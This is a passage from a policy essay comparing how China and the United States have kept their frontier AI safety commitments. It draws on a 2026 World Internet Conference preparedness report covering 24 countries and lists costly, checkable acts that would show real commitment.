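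People who worry about catastrophic risks also hold influential positions. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the standards body's new working group on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, he called at its first meeting for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. Singer and colleagues think the association's experts seem genuinely concerned and may be influencing China's leaders. Z.ai's chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. No leader of an American developer in the index signed it.

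The opposing case is that China gains influence by talking about safety and has so far given up little. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backs the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, while its priority at home is economic growth. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that people could lose control of AI but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

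China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one emerging elsewhere. Chinese safety standards also cover political content, so a developer can spend heavily on safety and mostly improve its censorship. Zhou's proposal to recognise foreign test results would therefore work only if both sides tested for the same dangers.

Both cases are partly right. The technical work is too detailed to be only for diplomatic show, and the experts behind it worried about AI before doing so was useful for diplomacy. But their concern does not bind developers, and China has not yet turned its statements about frontier risk into rules that would delay a leading company's model. American developers have published more than Chinese ones, but the US government has become less willing to make international promises.

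### A comparison of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, compares how well prepared 24 countries, including the United States and China, are to govern frontier AI. Researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law requires developers to report incidents. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S (the best) to D on every indicator. The tiers reflect the laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026.

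To reach the second-highest tier for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty and a public record of handling at least one incident. A law that nobody has used earns a B at most, so the method is more demanding than a count of laws.

Countries did best on general institutions. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements (the report's top two tiers) for setting and updating standards. More than 40% had them for disclosure, and a similar share for independent verification. The share was under 30% for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders, about a quarter for incident reporting, and about a fifth for controlling deployment. A treaty that required governments to exchange warnings would therefore commit most of these countries to something they don't yet do reliably.

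The comparison measures preparedness, so it can't show which of the two countries has kept its commitments. It also deliberately gives no overall scores or rankings. Its written findings compare income groups, and the high-income group, which includes the United States, is better prepared than the upper-middle-income group, which includes China. But an average that combines China with Mexico and Thailand reveals little about China. A "no" also means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a secretive government may look less prepared than it is.

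The report comes from the World Internet Conference, which is Chinese-backed, and its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax. Zeng Yi, one of the report's leaders, also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association and sat on the panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. Foreign contributors and a co-leader from the University of Cambridge offset these ties somewhat, as do the published criteria, which let anyone repeat the coding. A separate index from Fudan University in Shanghai does rank countries, and it put the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

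### What this record predicts about binding duties

Nearly all of these promises were voluntary, so the record mostly shows how governments and companies behave when breaking a promise has few consequences for them. American developers usually published the documents they had promised but loosened the pledges that might have forced them to halt development. The Chinese signatories did not even publish the documents. A duty to halt development should therefore be harder to secure than a duty to file a specific report by a fixed date, and it would need much stronger enforcement.

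Chinese companies have neglected a voluntary pledge, but this is weak evidence that they would ignore a law. They already register models and assess them before launch because regulators require it. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that if regulators became concerned about frontier risks, they could use the same registry and assessments to address them. It is less certain that Beijing would impose such a duty on its leading companies and let foreigners see the results.

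The main doubt about the United States is whether a duty would outlast the president who accepted it. The revocation of the 2023 order suggests that foreign governments should put little trust in an American promise that rests only on an executive order. An act of Congress would be harder to undo. The state and European disclosure laws will show how American developers treat binding duties, but the laws are too new to provide much evidence yet.

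More speeches and signatures would add little to what we know. The following acts would be more informative, because each would cost the government or company something and outsiders could check it:

- *China's regulators* add tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons to the assessment before launch, then publicly delay a leading model that fails.
- *CAICT* publishes its results with the companies' names, including the bad ones, and tests the models again after the companies have fixed them.
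- *Z.ai, MiniMax or 01.AI* publishes a framework with measurable limits and later restricts a model for exceeding one.
- *Congress* writes the American centre's testing work into law, with a duty to warn other governments of severe dangers.
- *The American centre* brings a closed American model to a joint test by the Network and lets the other members publish what they find.

The first and last would be the strongest evidence, because in both a government would risk an unwelcome result for one of its own leading companies. Neither government has yet done this to keep an international commitment on AI.
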